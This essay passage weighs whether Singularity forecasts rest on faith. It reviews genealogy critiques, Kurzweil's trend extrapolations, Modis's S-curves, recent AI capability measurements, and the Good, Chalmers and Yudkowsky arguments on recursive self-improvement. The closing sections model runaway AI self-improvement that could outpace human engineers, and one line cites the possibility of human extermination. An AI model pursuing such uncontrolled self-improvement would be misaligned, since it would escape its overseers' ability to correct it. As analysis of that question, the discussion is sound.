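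Horgan made a legitimate argument of this type in Scientific American in 2010. The *New York Times* had described executives and investors competing for places, at up to $25,000 each, on courses at Singularity University, which Google's founders had helped Kurzweil establish. Horgan used his retort about smart Catholics and Buddhists to reject these people's testimony, not to conclude that the Singularity was false.

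Yudkowsky had accepted most of this long before he answered Horgan. In *The Genetic Fallacy*, Yudkowsky (2008) calls the fallacy a strange idea at first sight, since a belief's causes are what make it reliable or unreliable. People trust a chess computer's move because they know how the program searches, even though they can't check the search. He advises readers to distrust people with untrustworthy motives "if they cannot present arguments independent of their own authority", and adopts Hal Finney's suggestion to call the sound version "the genetic heuristic". But he wants people to deal with technical arguments first where they exist.

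Boudry goes further and thinks the concept of the fallacy is itself flawed. Few beliefs outside mathematics have such solid support that their history makes no difference. If a friend says the CIA is tapping his phone, and you learn that he suffers from persecutory delusions, you stop taking the claim seriously, even though it could still be true. A reader objected that Boudry had confused whether a belief is true with whether it is reasonable to hold, and that origins affect only the second. The objection is correct, but most people who read about the Singularity are trying to decide what it is reasonable to believe. Readers who can check Kurzweil's data should do that and ignore his hopes about his father, but those hopes are relevant to readers who have to take his word. The reply therefore works only to the extent that advocates have offered arguments outsiders can assess without trusting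 them.

### Fedorov and other ancestors

Some critics wrote about the history of the idea instead of the psychology of believers. A week after publishing his three arguments against the Singularity, Stross wrote a post called "Federov's Rapture" about Nikolai Fyodorov, a nineteenth-century Russian Orthodox teacher and librarian. Stross saw Fyodorov's writings as one of the main sources of Extropian thought. According to Boing Boing's (2011) summary of the post, Fyodorov believed that humanity was on the way to perfection and that death was the clearest sign of how far it had to go. He thought a common struggle against death would unite everyone and end in immortality for the living and resurrection for the dead. People would then have to colonize the oceans and space to avoid overcrowding.

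On LessWrong, the discussion site that grew out of Yudkowsky's writing, jfm (2011), in *Charlie Stross: Federov's Rapture*, linked to the post and wondered whether it was more than guilt by association. Other members answered with parodies. One asked whether all geometers must be vegetarians because Pythagoras was one. Another argued that modern vegetarians must have a flawed ideology because it comes from people who didn't believe in irrational numbers. A third parody went from the Enlightenment back to the Reformation and then to Martin Luther's hatred of Jews, and concluded that anyone who claims the heritage of the Enlightenment is an antisemite. Even a member who had little sympathy for transhumanism found the history interesting but the argument weak.

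In the most useful reply, one member wrote that Fyodorov's religion matters only if modern transhumanists share some of his mistaken beliefs, and that transhumanism itself can't count as one of them, because that would assume what the critic has to prove. Kurzweil's hope of getting his father back does resemble Fyodorov's hope of raising the dead. But *Machines of Loving Grace* contains a better objection to it, which would apply even if Fyodorov had never lived: nobody knows how to collect the memories even of a living brain, or how to build an AI that could turn them into a perfect simulation of a person.

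Richard Kennaway, another member, pointed out that Stross never said whether he thought transhumanism was bunk, a realistic extrapolation or merely good material for fiction. Stross can't have committed the genetic fallacy without drawing a conclusion, though readers may infer one from the word "Rapture" in his title. Kennaway had tried to write a response for Stross's blog, arguing that tracing an idea to religious roots is like tracing humans back to apes. He gave up because he couldn't phrase it without sounding like a proselytizing Christian posting on LessWrong.

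The same thread discussed Bringsjord (2011), an abstract of the paper that called singularitarians fideists. That accusation is about a lack of evidence, not the origins of the belief, so citing the genetic fallacy could not answer it. One member argued instead that fideists think faith can do without evidence, whereas singularitarians think that they need evidence and have it, so "the worst they can be is wrong". This is a fair point about the word, but it doesn't show that they have the evidence. Another member called Bringsjord "a complete joke" because he had once used the behavior of soap films to argue for P = NP, a claim in computer science that most experts reject. A bad argument on one subject is some reason to distrust its author on another, but distrusting Bringsjord on these grounds is also a genetic argument, and the thread had just mocked Stross for making one.

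Cabinet (2017), a later essay, comes much closer to the fallacy than Stross did. It compares Kurzweil's vision with that of Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit paleontologist who expected human minds to converge in a final unity. Technology writers discussed Teilhard widely in the 1990s, so Kurzweil could hardly have missed him, but *The Singularity Is Near* never mentions him. The essay treats this omission as significant, and the overlap as a reason to doubt that Kurzweil reached his forecast by rational deduction. Even if he took the whole picture from Teilhard, he might have found good evidence for it later, as chemists did for Kekulé's dream. The omission may reflect on Kurzweil's candor, but readers would still have to look at his data to judge the forecast.

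### Proudfoot and Heylighen

In "Software Immortals: Science or Faith?", the philosopher Diane Proudfoot criticized "technological supernaturalism", the belief that a godlike AI will one day resurrect people as immortal software. She offered a psychological explanation for the belief, along with arguments that don't depend on that explanation. Her chapter appeared in *The Singularity Hypothesis*, the same collection as Bringsjord's paper and the replies to it. She set out the belief's parallels with the traditional promise of heaven and suggested that terror management theory could explain its appeal. According to this theory, people control their fear of death by holding on to beliefs that promise some way of outlasting death. The theory is about people in general, so it can't show that any particular singularitarian is afraid.

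Proudfoot did not commit the fallacy. She wrote in a note that her explanation doesn't falsify the Singularity hypothesis, any more than it falsifies the claims of religion. Her case against software immortality rests on the logic of identity. Suppose a machine makes two copies of a dead woman's mind, A and B. If A is the woman and B is the woman, then A and B must be the same person, because two things identical to a third are identical to each other. But A and B could live in different places and never meet. If neither is the woman, she hasn't survived. This argument doesn't depend on anyone's fear of death, so an advocate can't dismiss it by accusing Proudfoot of psychoanalysis.

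In his printed reply, Francis Heylighen, who studies complex systems, accepted the parallels, found the psychological theory plausible, and relied on origins more heavily than Proudfoot had. He thought it obvious that religion had directly inspired the technological version. The physicist Frank Tipler, who had predicted a universal resurrection by computer, was a devout Catholic. Heylighen suspected that even firm atheists absorb the idea of an afterlife from the culture around them, and may reinterpret it scientifically to weaken its power to make converts.

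Heylighen disagreed with Proudfoot about identity and accused her of nitpicking. He argued that people change too much for strict rules about identity to apply to them. He had little in common with himself at five, but he was the same person because his body and personality had changed gradually and without a break. A mind that an AI rebuilt decades after death, with no body and in a different environment, would lack this continuity. But if surgeons replaced a living person's parts with electronics one at a time, the continuity might survive, and so might the person. He therefore thought some kind of technological immortality was possible in principle, even though he believed the hope for it came from religion. Advocates can likewise accept that their forecast has religious origins and still defend it.

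### Hughes and TESCREAL

The argument over ancestry returned in the 2020s, when the philosopher Émile Torres and the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru coined "TESCREAL" for a group of beliefs popular in Silicon Valley: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism (the tradition that descends from Fyodorov), rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They linked these beliefs to eugenics, racism and right-wing politics. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan asked whether the label is informative.

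James Hughes, a sociologist who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and the neuroscientist Eli Sennesh replied in "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL". They shared some of the criticisms, especially of the technology elite, but thought that Torres and Gebru were drawing connections the way conspiracy theorists do. They argued that a better history would show that each of the seven philosophies has a progressive wing, which the critics had ignored. They also worried that wholesale condemnation was discouraging people from thinking about the future just when they needed to.

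Like Kurzweil with Gilder, Hughes and Sennesh mostly disputed the facts of the genealogy and not its relevance. That was sensible, because much of the TESCREAL critique concerns politics, and a movement's history and friends are good evidence of what it will do with money and power. Critics would commit the genetic fallacy only if they concluded from the eugenics in that history that superhuman AI is impossible. The charge that critics are conspiracy theorists is less convincing, because the overlap between these groups is no secret, and several of the seven labels fit both Yudkowsky and Bostrom. The charge also accounts for the critics' views without answering their arguments. Hughes and Sennesh returned to the subject in November 2025 on *Are We Living in Fast Times?*, an episode of the podcast Bungacast about what is wrong with the acronym and what an alternative to "bourgeois futurism"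 might look like.

One opponent of the label wrote a genealogy of Torres and Gebru's own rhetoric. *Exploring the Anti-TESCREAL Ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces it to Catholic and royalist Anglican polemics against Calvinism and names the resulting bundle "R9PRESENTATIONALism" (the "9P" stands for nine words beginning with P). The first commenter asked whether the post was satire. Another found it fascinating and asked how to check whether any of it was true. The author promised sources in later posts and admitted to finding the Singularity a bit silly too. But even if every step from the seventeenth century onward is correct, Torres and Gebru could still be right about Silicon Valley.

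## The reply that the forecasts extend measured trends

Kurzweil answers the charge that his forecasts rest on faith mainly with data, and he published more of it than any other advocate. He says he is extending trends that anybody can measure, whereas a preacher who expects the Rapture relies on scripture.

### The law of accelerating returns

What he measured was the price of computing. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, took 49 well-known calculators and computers from across the twentieth century and plotted how many instructions per second each one delivered per $1,000, after adjusting for inflation. If this number doubles at regular intervals, it grows exponentially, and after t years it is

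C(t) = C0 × 2^(t/d)

where C0 is the number at the start and d is the doubling time in years. If d is 2, then after 10 years $1,000 buys 2^5, or 32, times as much computing as before. On a chart where each step up the axis multiplies by ten, growth of this kind makes a straight line.

Kurzweil's data points bent upward even on that chart because the doubling time was getting shorter. Computing per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950 and every two years between 1950 and 1966, and by 2001 he thought it was doubling every year.

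His explanation starts with feedback. Engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's, so progress speeds up further progress. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the mathematical appendix to his 2005 book, assumes that the power of computers is proportional to W, the world's knowledge of how to build them, and that W grows at a rate proportional to that power. W therefore grows by the same percentage every year, which gives an exponential with a fixed doubling time. To make the doubling time shrink, Kurzweil adds money. Computing was a handful of projects in the 1940s and a trillion-dollar industry by 2005, and as computers become more useful, people spend more on improving them. If that spending also grows exponentially, the equation becomes

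dW/dt = k × e^(ct) × W

where k and c are constants. The percentage growth rate, k × e^(ct), now rises every year. Since the doubling time is roughly 0.69 divided by the growth rate, it keeps falling. Kurzweil calls the result "double" exponential growth.

The forecast is extremely sensitive to d.

| Doubling time | Gain over 20 years | Years to a million-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | about 1,000,000 times | 20 |
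| 1.5 years | about 10,000 times | 30 |
| 2 years | about 1,000 times | 40 |
| 2.5 years | about 250 times | 50 |
| 3 years | about 100 times | 60 |

Computing performance per dollar did rise by about 55 percent a year between 1940 and 2001, doubling roughly every nineteen months. Kurzweil (2006) was fairly careful about which forecasts this trend supported. He granted that some things are hard to predict, but said he could give a figure for the cost of a given amount of computing in 2010 that was likely to be correct.

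Kurzweil's prediction that the doubling time would keep shrinking has done much worse. In *Trends in GPU Price-Performance*, Hobbhahn and Besiroglu (2022) studied 470 graphics processors, the type of chip that runs most AI, released between 2006 and 2021. They found that performance per dollar doubled about every two and a half years, while Kurzweil's curve required a doubling time of about one year that kept getting shorter. Performance per dollar in these chips still grew exponentially, but the doubling time did not shrink as his predicted dates required.

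### From cheap computing to 2029 and 2045

To turn a forecast about computing into one about intelligence, Kurzweil needed to know how much computing a brain does. He settled on 10^16 calculations per second, the top of a range he derived from computer models of individual brain regions. The curve in his appendix reaches that level for $1,000 in about 2023. Simulating every neuron and connection in detail would take about 10^19, a thousand times more. On his curve this adds only eight or nine years, because by then computing doubles in less than a year. If it doubled every two and a half years, the delay would be 25 years. An error in his estimate for the brain would therefore matter little, but only if he was right about the doubling time.

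A mind needs software as well as computing power. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) noted that the resolution of brain scans was doubling every year and expected researchers to understand how every region of the brain works within two decades. He predicted good software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s and a machine that could pass the Turing test by the end of that decade, a date he has long given as 2029. Scan resolution is a measured trend, but the step from sharper scans to understanding the brain is a judgment about neuroscience, not an extension of that trend.

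AI developers then built systems that can converse and write software by training very large networks on human writing, without first working out how the brain does it. This only slightly weakens Kurzweil's case, because in his 2006 answer to Kelly he described reverse-engineering the brain as something like an existence proof, showing that there was at least one way to get the software. But the trend in brain scanning, to which he devoted many pages, played little part in developing these systems.

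Kurzweil chose 2045 as the date of the Singularity based on further multiplication. If each of ten billion human brains performs 10^16 calculations per second, the whole human race performs 10^26. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power in the mid-2040s, though the curve in his appendix reaches that level in 2049. A trillion dollars, about what the world was already spending on computing each year, would then buy a billion times as much. He thought that adding so much intelligence in a single year would transform human life.

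Nothing special happens to the curve in 2045. Someone who thought a thousand times the intelligence of the human race was enough for the Singularity could pick an earlier year from the same chart.

### Why the Singularity is always near

The word "singularity" suggests a point where a quantity becomes infinite, but an exponential 2^(t/d), with doubling time d, is finite at every time t. The curve also has the same shape everywhere, because moving along it by one doubling time multiplies every value by two, which is the same as relabeling the vertical axis. Kurzweil's double exponential grows much faster, but it too is finite at every date.

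Some growth laws do have a singular point. If knowledge grows at a rate proportional to its square, so that dW/dt = W^2, the solution is W = 1/(T − t), and W becomes infinite at time T. Worley's toy AI behaves like this, with each round of improvement taking half as long as the one before. Kurzweil considers such laws in his appendix but rejects them, because infinite knowledge is hard to imagine in a world with limited matter and energy and because the data fit a double exponential.

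Kevin Kelly based his essay "The Singularity Is Always Near" on how exponential curves look when graphed. In Veneer Magazine's text of the essay, he describes a graph of machine intelligence that "appears to approach the straight-up vertical limit of infinity". But that appearance depends on where the graph stops. On a linear scale, the last few doublings look almost vertical and everything before them looks flat. A chart drawn thirty years later will show a new steep rise at its right-hand edge, and the earlier rise will look flat. People at any point on an exponential could therefore conclude that the great change is just ahead of them.

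Kelly applied the argument to one of Kurzweil's best-known charts, "Countdown to Singularity". It plots milestones such as the first cells, agriculture and the personal computer, with the number of years before the present on one axis and the time to the next milestone on the other. Both axes are logarithmic, and the points fall close to a straight line. Roughly, this means that the wait for the next milestone is always the same fraction of the time left until the present. If the fraction is one-half, a milestone 800 years ago leads to others 400, 200 and 100 years ago, and the intervals shrink toward zero at the present. But the present is the date when somebody drew the chart, so a scholar in 1500 who listed the turning points of history might well have produced a similar line ending in 1500.

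Kelly cited the blogger Kevin Drum, who had extended the line past the present to show how absurd the result was. Kurzweil called the extension "utterly invalid" and agreed with Kelly's reasons. He wrote that a straight line supports a forecast only if the time axis is an ordinary one, and that the milestone charts show only that the pace of change has increased. He also agreed that the Singularity "is not a discrete event". These are fair answers, but he still calls the chart a countdown while saying that nobody may use it as one.

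Kelly's argument also has a weakness, which one of his readers pointed out in 2026. A smooth rise in computing might produce a sudden change in what machines can do or in how people organize their work, just as water cools smoothly and then freezes at a definite temperature. Kelly agreed, saying he had confused the explosion in intelligence with the transition it might cause. He added that such a transition could come "any day now". The mathematics therefore doesn't rule out a sudden change, even though it shows that the curve does not pick out a date.

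### Modis and the S-curve

Theodore Modis, a physicist who forecasts business trends, objected that nothing grows exponentially for long. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, starts from the logistic curve, which biologists use for a population of rabbits in a fenced field. The rabbits multiply at a rate proportional both to the number already there and to the room still left. Their number at time t is

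X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−a(t − t0)))

where M is the most rabbits the field can hold, t0 is the midpoint of the growth and a sets how steep it is. Early on, when there is plenty of room, the curve is almost identical to an exponential. Later it bends over and flattens into an S.

Modis then tried to estimate how much growth was left. Kurzweil often writes that technology is reaching the "knee" of the curve, where growth becomes explosive. Modis points out that an exponential has no knee, so he took the word to mean the time when a trend starts to have a serious effect on society. For American oil production, transistors on a chip and world population, he found that this happened when the trend was between 7 and 13 percent of the way to its ceiling. American oil production, for example, looked exponential from 1859 to 1951. By the early 1930s cars had replaced almost all the horses, and production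 had reached about 7 percent of its eventual total. If computing is at its knee, it can grow by a factor of perhaps 7 to 14, while Kurzweil's forecasts require a factor of many billions.

*The Singularity Hypothesis* printed replies by Vinge and Kurzweil straight after Modis's chapter. Both had been saying for years that individual technologies reach limits. The Australian writer Damien Broderick describes a 1995 talk in which Vinge said that successful technologies "are usually a superposition of saturating curves". When one method levels off, another takes over. In 2001 Kurzweil said that electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits had each followed an S-curve. When engineers could no longer shrink vacuum tubes, they turned to transistors, and overall growth continued.

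Modis replied that a series of small S-curves is often part of a larger one, which also flattens. He added that products replace one another faster as the larger curve nears its ceiling, so a laborer who loads computers onto trucks and sees the names on the boxes change three times as often could conclude that the technology is about 87 percent exhausted. Kurzweil would have read the same change as a sign of acceleration, so faster product turnover cannot settle which of them is right.

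The S-curve argument is right about the very long run, since the universe is finite. Modis reports that Kurzweil admits this but expects the ceiling to come only after the Singularity. The important question is how high the ceiling is, and early data are almost useless for answering it. In Modis's chapter, an S-curve fitted to world population in the twentieth century levels off at no more than about ten billion, while one fitted to the past two thousand years levels off at 1.75 trillion.

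Growth has since passed the limits that he himself predicted. He expected the number of transistors on a microprocessor to grow by less than a factor of eight before it leveled off. The last chip on his chart, which Intel was about to release, had about 3 billion transistors, but Apple released one with 92 billion in 2023. He thought Internet use in the United States had already reached its limit at 72 percent of the population, but it has since passed 90 percent.

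Modis also undercuts his own conclusion. He writes that computing will fall at least 25 orders of magnitude short of the 10^50 operations per second that Kurzweil imagined, mostly because nobody will want that much. But a computer exactly 25 orders of magnitude short would still perform 10^25 operations per second, a billion times Kurzweil's figure for a human brain. A limit at that level would not prevent anything that most people would call a Singularity.

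He is more convincing about the milestones, because he collected the data for one of Kurzweil's central charts. He says only twelve of the fifteen lists of great events were independent. One came without dates, which he filled in, and another consisted of his own guesses. One of the weaker sources was a class assignment that a biology professor had posted online. He also suggests that the milestones may cluster near the present because people remember recent events better. As an example, he mentions that someone had just told him Facebook belonged on the list.

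### Guesswork and faith

Broderick was on Kurzweil's side and thought the Singularity, which he called the Spike, was quite likely. Yet in *Excerpts from The Spike*, Broderick (2001) writes that extending a curve into the future is "nothing but guesswork and faith". He argues that nobody can know what a physicist will discover in ten years, and that people often choose an exponential only because it is the next simplest curve after a straight line. On a "bogosity" scale from 0 to 10, he gives the theory of evolution 0, cold fusion about 9, and the supposed curve of scientific progress toward superhuman intelligence 5.

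Broderick tested whether computing was still accelerating by looking at the largest known prime number, a record set by computer searches. The record rose from 378,632 digits in September 1996 to more than two million in June 1999, and he reported an estimate that someone had nearly an 80 percent chance of finding a prime with three million digits by November 2001. Someone found one with four million that month. But growth then slowed, and by October 2024 the record was 41 million digits. The number of digits had doubled about once a year in the late 1990s and only about once every six years since. The two-year forecast was right, but extending the late-1990s trend for twenty-five years would have given a number far too large.

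Others had already made that kind of mistake. In *Terrible Angels*, Broderick (2012) recalls a 1961 essay by the writer G. Harry Stine, "Science Fiction Is Too Conservative", and calls its projections "wildly optimistic and erroneous". When Broderick asked him in 1996 what he now thought, Stine replied that science fiction was still too conservative.

The "faith" in Broderick's phrase is weaker than the faith Bringsjord and colleagues meant. Every forecaster has to assume that some conditions will persist, as does anyone who plans by a train timetable, and that assumption is not fideism. But Broderick's admission does mean that the data alone cannot support the forecast. Kurzweil conceded this to Kelly when he wrote that a straight line may be extended only if the next technologies are available "and will not saturate". The line cannot show whether they are available, so he had to make an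 engineering argument. His candidate for the next technology was three-dimensional computing, probably with carbon nanotubes. Chipmakers now stack some circuits in layers, but they still make them from silicon.

### Did Kurzweil answer Lanier?

Jaron Lanier had objected both to the forecast and to its resemblance to a religion. On the website Edge in 2000, he listed six beliefs of the people he called cybernetic totalists. The last was "the astonishing belief in an eschatological cataclysm in our lifetimes", in which computers become the masters of matter and life. (Eschatology is the theology of the end of the world.) He suspected that people believed this because they confused ideal computers with real ones. Hardware improved every year, but programs remained clumsy and liable to crash.

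Kurzweil (2001) answered the point about software in *One Half of an Argument*. He wrote that in 1985 a $5,000 speech recognition program had a vocabulary of 1,000 words and required users to pause between words. By 2001, a $50 program had a vocabulary of 100,000 words and could recognize continuous speech. Lanier had complained that computers responded to a keypress more slowly than they had fifteen years earlier, and Kurzweil invited him to try working on a fifteen-year-old machine. Kurzweil also estimated that programmers' productivity was doubling about every six years.

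That figure supports Lanier's argument more than Kurzweil seems to have noticed. At that rate, programmers become ten times as productive in twenty years, while the amount of computing a dollar buys, if it doubles every year, grows a millionfold. Kurzweil relied on knowledge of the brain to make up the difference. Lanier was therefore right that software was the weak point, though it could be overcome, as Kurzweil argued.

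Kurzweil answered Lanier's phrase "eschatological cataclysm" in two paragraphs. He took it as a complaint that the event would be undesirable, and replied that it was "neither utopian nor dystopian", since technology had always been used for both good and harm. But Lanier was describing the form of the belief, a final transformation within the believers' own lifetimes, and Kurzweil did not discuss that. He went on to call evolution "a spiritual direction", moving rapidly toward the unlimited intelligence, beauty and love that people have attributed to God. That statement is strong evidence for the critics' claim that the belief resembles religion.

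Four years later Kurzweil answered his critics in the ninth chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, under fourteen headings. Lanier's arguments fall under software and "lock-in", the idea that people get stuck with old technology. Modis's fall under "The Criticism from Malthus". None of the headings covers the comparison with religion. The nearest, "The Criticism from Theism", concerns William Dembski, a defender of intelligent design, who objected on religious grounds that matter alone could not account for the human mind. Kurzweil had answered Gilder's remark about lost faith in the seventh chapter by describing how he came to study trends.

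Kurzweil gave another talk on his critics at the 2009 Singularity Summit. According to The New Atlantis (2009), he opened by saying that if everything was going to hell in a handbasket, exponentially growing technologies "will save us". He then listed things computers now did that people had once said they never would. He also argued against giving up dangerous technologies, because a ban would deprive people of the benefits, require a totalitarian government and drive the research underground. The reporter thought the first of these points important and most of the rest too easy, and wrote that Kurzweil "doesn't engage the smartest critics". The New Atlantis is hostile to transhumanism, so its opinion carries a little less weight. But its account of the talk includes no reply to the religious comparison, even though Kurzweil had chosen to speak about his critics.

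### Curves of what AI can do

Kurzweil had to infer intelligence from the price of computing. Researchers now measure what AI systems can do, and the resulting curves fit his argument better than the ones he used.

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2026 it reported that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. "The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026" reported a record of 174, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, five points above the previous best. The rise is steady and well documented, but a point on the index, unlike a dollar or a second, is not a quantity of anything. A reader cannot tell from a score of 174 how much further a system would have to go to run a laboratory.

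METR, an organization that tests AI systems, uses a unit that is easier to interpret. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West, Becker and colleagues timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and found the task length at which each AI system succeeded half the time. For the best systems, that length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, reaching roughly an hour. In January 2026 METR revised the figures, using more long tasks, and put the doubling time since 2023 at a little over four months. Even at the slower rate, an hour in early 2025 becomes a working day by December 2026. The best models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

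The results also count against a more relevant objection than Modis's. *The Slowdown Hypothesis* (Plebe and Perconti, 2012) argued that research on intelligence keeps uncovering new problems. For example, when scientists learned how some brain cells detect edges, they discovered how much more about vision they had to explain. In the paper's model, a field of research gives rise to new ones every five or eight years, and AI gets no closer to human performance in a century. Its example from language was a tiny network that learned some grammar in 1990, which Plebe and Perconti thought nobody had matched in the twenty years since. This was a reasonable reading of the record in 2012, but AI systems have since mastered conversation, translation and programming without solving each new problem separately.

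The trend reply is now a strong answer to the charge that forecasts of AI capability rest on faith. Someone who expects AI systems to be considerably more capable in two years is extending a measured curve a short way, and has better evidence than most forecasters get. The evidence is weaker for longer forecasts. It also does not show that machines will start improving themselves at a runaway pace, and Yudkowsky, who expects that, does not base his argument on trend graphs.

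### What no curve measures

Critics who spoke of the Rapture seldom mocked measured trends such as the price of transistors. In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson finds Kurzweil humane and occasionally wise, but summarizes Kurzweil's book as promising "the dreams of the ancient religions", among them eternal life. Kurzweil makes these promises in the same chapter as his charts and in the same confident tone, so a reader can easily miss where the measurements stop.

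One promise is that people will be able to live as long as they want. Kurzweil connects this to his law by treating biology as an information technology, and the cost of reading DNA has fallen exponentially. But the maximum human lifespan has not risen in the same way, and a fall in the cost of reading genes doesn't show similar progress in curing the diseases they cause. In *Thinkism*, Kelly again doubts that intelligence alone could overcome death. A very clever machine would still have to test its ideas on cells and bodies, which age at their own speed. Faster computers might make better guesses about which treatments to try, or simulate some of the experiments, but biologists would have to work out how much time that would save, because charts of computing per dollar don't measure it.

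Kurzweil also expects people to move their minds into computers. *Responses to contrarianism in AI* reprints his answer to the objection that a copy would have to reproduce the exact quantum state of a brain. He replies that his own quantum state changes from one sentence to the next, and that a copy of him from a minute ago would still pass "a 'Ray Kurzweil' Turing test". This is a good reply to that objection, but the test shows only that the copy would talk like him. It does not answer Proudfoot's objection about copies and identity, or show that the copy would be conscious. Kurzweil had told Lanier in 2001 that science cannot measure subjective experience and that no conceivable device could definitely detect it. If he is right, there will never be a measured trend in subjective experience to extend.

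The last of Kurzweil's six epochs of evolution is "The Universe Wakes Up". In it, intelligence spreads out from Earth and reorganizes matter and energy until the whole universe is computing, which he calls the universe's ultimate destiny. How long this takes depends on whether anything can travel faster than light. He calls faster-than-light travel "highly speculative", but writes that if there is even a slight exception to the limit, our descendants will find a way to use it.

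## The reply that self-improving AI is a mechanism, not a miracle

Some advocates think Kurzweil's charts were the wrong place to look for evidence. They argue instead that once AI systems can do the work of AI researchers, each improvement will help bring about the next. In their view, the Singularity requires only engineering, and doubters should be able to say which step would fail.

### Good's argument and Chalmers's premises

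In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that people could put a good enough machine to work designing a better one, and that an explosion would "clearly occur". He wrote that it might end in Utopia or in the extermination of the human race. He opened his better-known paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), by claiming that "the survival of man depends on" building such a machine early. Critics who look for salvation in Singularity writing can cite that line, but Good's argument works without it.

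The philosopher David Chalmers filled in a step that Good had skipped. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) imagines that people build a machine better than any human at designing machines. It can design a better machine than people can. But people designed this one, so it can design a better machine than itself, and the same reasoning applies to its successor. Chalmers sets out the argument as three premises:

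1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. If there is, there will soon be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
3. If there is, there will soon be AI as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse.

He allows centuries for the first premise and decades for each of the others. All three hold only "absent defeaters", which are disasters, decisions not to continue, and anything else that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to build other such systems. He keeps this definition narrow because if a defeater were anything that prevented a singularity, the conclusion would be true but worthless.

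Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely, and that the simulation would be an AI. The second premise requires only a method of building AI that engineers can improve a little further. The third rests on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. None of these arguments relies on Kurzweil's curves. Chalmers thought software was the main obstacle and hardware trends were "not a good guide". He put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat more than half, and would have been surprised to see it within thirty years.

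The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of machines could improve forever without getting very far if each gain was much smaller than the one before. Chalmers replied in *The Singularity: A Reply* that he had ruled this out by requiring every step to be at least a certain size. He was right about the logic, but he agreed that a critic could still deny that AI systems would keep taking steps of that size. Nothing in Good's reasoning shows that they would, since a machine that can design a better machine might design one that is only slightly better.

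### Yudkowsky's k

Yudkowsky treats the size of the steps as the whole question. In his exchange with Horgan, he supposed that an AI finds an improvement of size d, which makes it smart enough to find another of size k × d, then another of size k × k × d, and so on. After n rounds the total gain is

d × (1 − k^n) / (1 − k)

for any k other than 1. If k is below 1, the total approaches a ceiling of d / (1 − k). If k stays above 1, there is no ceiling. With d set at 10, small differences in k soon become enormous.

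| k | Total after 10 rounds | After 20 rounds | After 40 rounds | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 45 | 49 | 50 | Levels off at 50 |
| 1 | 100 | 200 | 400 | Grows by 10 a round |
| 1.1 | 159 | 573 | 4,426 | Grows by more each round |

Yudkowsky calls the first outcome a fizzle and the last an explosion. The distinction matters less than it sounds, because a fizzle can also produce a large total. When k is 0.99, the total levels off at 1,000, and the explosive case in the table takes 26 rounds to reach that level.

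The letter k comes from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces by splitting uranium atoms. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes the first self-sustaining nuclear reaction, which Enrico Fermi started in a Chicago rackets court in December 1942. Fermi raised k to 1.0006, and the reaction doubled every two minutes until he shut it down. It grew that slowly only because a small share of the neutrons emerged after a delay. If the prompt neutrons, which emerge immediately, had given the same k on their own, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

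So the length of a round matters as much as k does. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) shows that if every round takes the same time, an AI's capability can never become infinite by any fixed date, however quickly the gains grow. That would require the rounds to shrink toward zero, as they do in Worley's toy example. Real rounds have been long. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) say in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that training a new model can take three months or more. At three months each, ten rounds would take two and a half years, whereas the Rapture is supposed to happen in an instant. Developers can shorten the rounds by improving a model they have already trained, though nobody knows how far that can go.

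### "Just plain weird"

Yudkowsky told Horgan that he disagrees with Kurzweil because of his model. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Yudkowsky said it is "just plain weird" to extend a graph of it past the point where it predicts smarter-than-human AI, because such an AI "breaks your graphs".

In 2001, Yudkowsky asked Kurzweil in person why his chart showed a $1,000 computer matching one human brain, then a thousand brains, then a billion, all on the same smooth trend. Kurzweil answered that superintelligent machines would keep the trend going. Yudkowsky thought this was backward, because the curve records how fast human engineers solved a series of problems, and faster engineers should produce a steeper curve. He allows that Kurzweil was answering on the spot and may have changed his mind since.

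Yudkowsky illustrates the point with a calculation that he does not ask anyone to believe. If the engineers who double the speed of computers every 18 months are themselves programs running on those computers, each doubling takes half as long as the last, as in Worley's example, and all the doublings together take no more than 36 months. He does believe that speeds would keep doubling at least every 18 months. For the pace to stay the same, chips would have to become harder to design at exactly the rate their designers became cleverer. A mind running a million times as fast as a human one could do as much thinking in 21 hours as a person could between the birth of Socrates and the death of Turing, and Yudkowsky doubts that it would still need 18 months to produce the next chip.

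Yudkowsky accepts that slow equipment could hold up fast thinkers, so he expects an AI to start by improving its own code. Chan and colleagues concentrate on software for the same reason.

Yudkowsky's criticism of Kurzweil is persuasive, but it means he can't use Kurzweil's measurements, the best evidence any advocate had against the faith claim, to support what he most expects. He cares only about the threshold at which AI becomes able to improve itself strongly, and he told Horgan, "We have no graph of progress toward this threshold". In his view it could therefore be near or far. He has to find evidence about k somewhere else.

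### Evidence about k

Most of Yudkowsky's evidence comes from human evolution. Natural selection has no foresight and works by keeping lucky mutations. Yet *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long to evolve from *Homo erectus* as *Homo erectus* had taken to evolve from *Australopithecus*. He concludes that better minds were not becoming drastically harder to produce.

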